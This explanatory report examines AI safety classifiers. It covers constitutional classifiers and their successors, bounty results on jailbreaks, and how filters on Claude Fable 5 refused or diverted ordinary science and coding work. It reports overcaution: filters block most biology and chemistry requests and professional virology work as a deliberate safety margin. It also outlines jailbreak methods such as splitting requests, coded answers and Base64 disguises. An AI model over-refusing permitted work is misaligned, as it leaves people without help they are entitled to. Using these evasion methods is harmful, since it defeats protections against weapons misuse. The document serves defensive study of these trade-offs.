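A filter's training is not always fully separate from ordinary language modelling. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues trained the filter that reads answers with a term that rewards predicting the next token, much like the pretraining term in the InstructGPT objective. But a separate output of the network gives the harm score, so the filter can predict harmful text well without scoring it as safe.

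Anthropic relies on this separation. In June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have broken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals is a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models and leaves the independent classifiers running. This reply nearly accepts Wei and colleagues' pessimism about the model but rejects it for the whole system.

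Filters have no conflict between refusing and following instructions, but they still make mistakes. They can miss a disguise that their training did not cover, which is a form of mismatched generalization. They also need a threshold for blocking, and lowering it blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests.

### Constitutional classifiers and their successors

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate example conversations, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them. Sharma and colleagues trained one filter on these examples to read prompts and another to read each answer as the chatbot writes it, so that the filter can stop the answer partway through.

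In an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks on the prototype, testers found no universal jailbreak for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the prototype was impractical because its filters would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version with the same content rules refused about 1.74% and blocked more of a sample of the testers' attacks. This looks like a much better trade-off between robustness and refusals, although the testers had not designed their attacks against the new version.

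The chemical-weapons version, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on chemists. This version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two ways past this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text for the chatbot to reassemble, or have the chatbot answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the conversation before it. To save computation, they then ran a filter that uses little of it first and sent only suspicious exchanges to one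 that uses more.

An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table lists the older design's cost as 100.

| System | Relative cost of the filters | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
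| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version used less compute than the older design, was more robust, and refused less ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its 0.050% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 0.073% in their table is the better baseline. The last step may still have traded more refusals for robustness, since refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% while the vulnerability rate fell.

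The evidence for that last gain in robustness is thin. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with an expected 3.7 at the older design's rate. Even at that rate, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one, if attempts were independent. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the testers' questions and rewards changed during the project. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

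A filter that forces attackers to use elaborate disguises can reduce the harm from successful jailbreaks as well as their number, because the disguises also make the model less capable. Two attacks of the kind that got past the older filter design reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Role-play and injected instructions usually reduce a capable model's ability much less.

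### Whether a filter must match the model it guards

Wei and colleagues argued that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. For example, GPT-4 could read requests encoded in Base64, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had filtered GPT-4's conversations, it could have missed both the encoded request and the encoded answer. This gap could widen as more capable models learn subtler ways to hide information.

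Some later evidence supports them. Sharma and colleagues trained filters from models of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that larger filters caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms. Scale improved safety in this experiment, but the filters' only task was to detect harm.

However, a filter can block text that looks encoded without decoding it, so it does not need to match every ability of the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues trained their prompt filter to reject attempts to set up coded communication. This makes a less capable filter harder to bypass, but it also blocks people with harmless reasons to use codes. The need for parity between filter and chatbot therefore depends partly on how much over-refusal is acceptable, because a less capable filter has to block more to be equally safe.

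The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* offers another way to meet the demand. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of numbers representing the model's internal state at a given token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. If the chatbot has decoded a disguised request, the probe may detect the harmful meaning without decoding anything itself.

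In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a separate filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a filter about a third of that size. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The probe uses the guarded model's internal representations with almost no extra computation, which fits the spirit of Wei and colleagues' principle without requiring a second large model. But the Sonnet 4 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

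### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic applied much broader filters to Claude Fable 5 when it launched the model in June 2026. When the filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that the filters would divert most biology and chemistry requests.

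The robustness results were strong. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, and it complied with none of them, even when the tester used 30 public jailbreak techniques.

Outside evaluators saw the cost when they gave Fable 5 ordinary benchmarks. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collected these reports from June.

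| Evaluator or test | Material | Refused or diverted to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful work | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These benchmarks contain more advanced science than most people's conversations, so the rates are compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions. The effect on scores also depended on whether another model answered the blocked questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI recorded 93.18% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered them and 55.56% when the refusals counted as failures. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the lost accuracy was concentrated in a few subjects.

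The model itself, which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share, was far less cautious. Anthropic reports that it very rarely refused harmless prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The evaluators tested different subjects, so the rates are not directly comparable. But Anthropic designed the filters to intervene on biology and cybersecurity, and the filters clearly account for much of the blocked work.

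Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the excess refusals as a deliberate "safety margin". The company set the filters to block some probably harmless requests so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still not reach dangerous material. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model. After Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity filters, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique over 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

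In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often in testing. Health and educational questions benefited most, while the filter continued to block professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests, but doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update. The filter may therefore have become both better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and less cautious about borderline requests.

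The June measurements no longer describe the current filters. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test using harmless exam questions, warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so any measured rate describes the classifier only at the time of the test. The newest version, Fable 5.2, still runs these checks on every request, and Anthropic says it is working to reduce false alarms.

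### Where the trade-off remains

The trade-off between safety and helpfulness has shrunk inside the models, at least on the requests that developers use to measure it. OpenAI's results are hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off. They are compatible with the view that each model still has to give up some of one to gain more of the other, but that better training allows more of both.

On dangerous scientific and cyber topics, many refusals of harmless requests now come from Anthropic's filters rather than its models. Some of these refusals have nothing to do with competing objectives. Suppose 1,000 people send the same virology question and one of them plans to make a weapon. A filter that receives only the question must block all of them or none, however capable it is. Better training can help a filter tell harmless requests from harmful ones only when their text differs.

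Information about the user can help with these cases, because it lets a company be cautious with some people without imposing the same refusals on everyone. Anthropic uses signals of an account's trustworthiness to reduce mistaken blocks on Opus 5 and 5.5, and gives some vetted organisations access to Mythos 5 with fewer filters. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is trained to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as high risk.

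Filters also make it harder to tell how much of the original conflict remains. A developer could test this by training an unfiltered model until it resisted adaptive attacks as well as the filtered system did. If the model still answered harmless scientific questions and followed harmless style and role-play instructions, the conflict would no longer matter much in practice. If it began refusing these requests, training would not have removed the trade-off, and the filters would have been hiding it.
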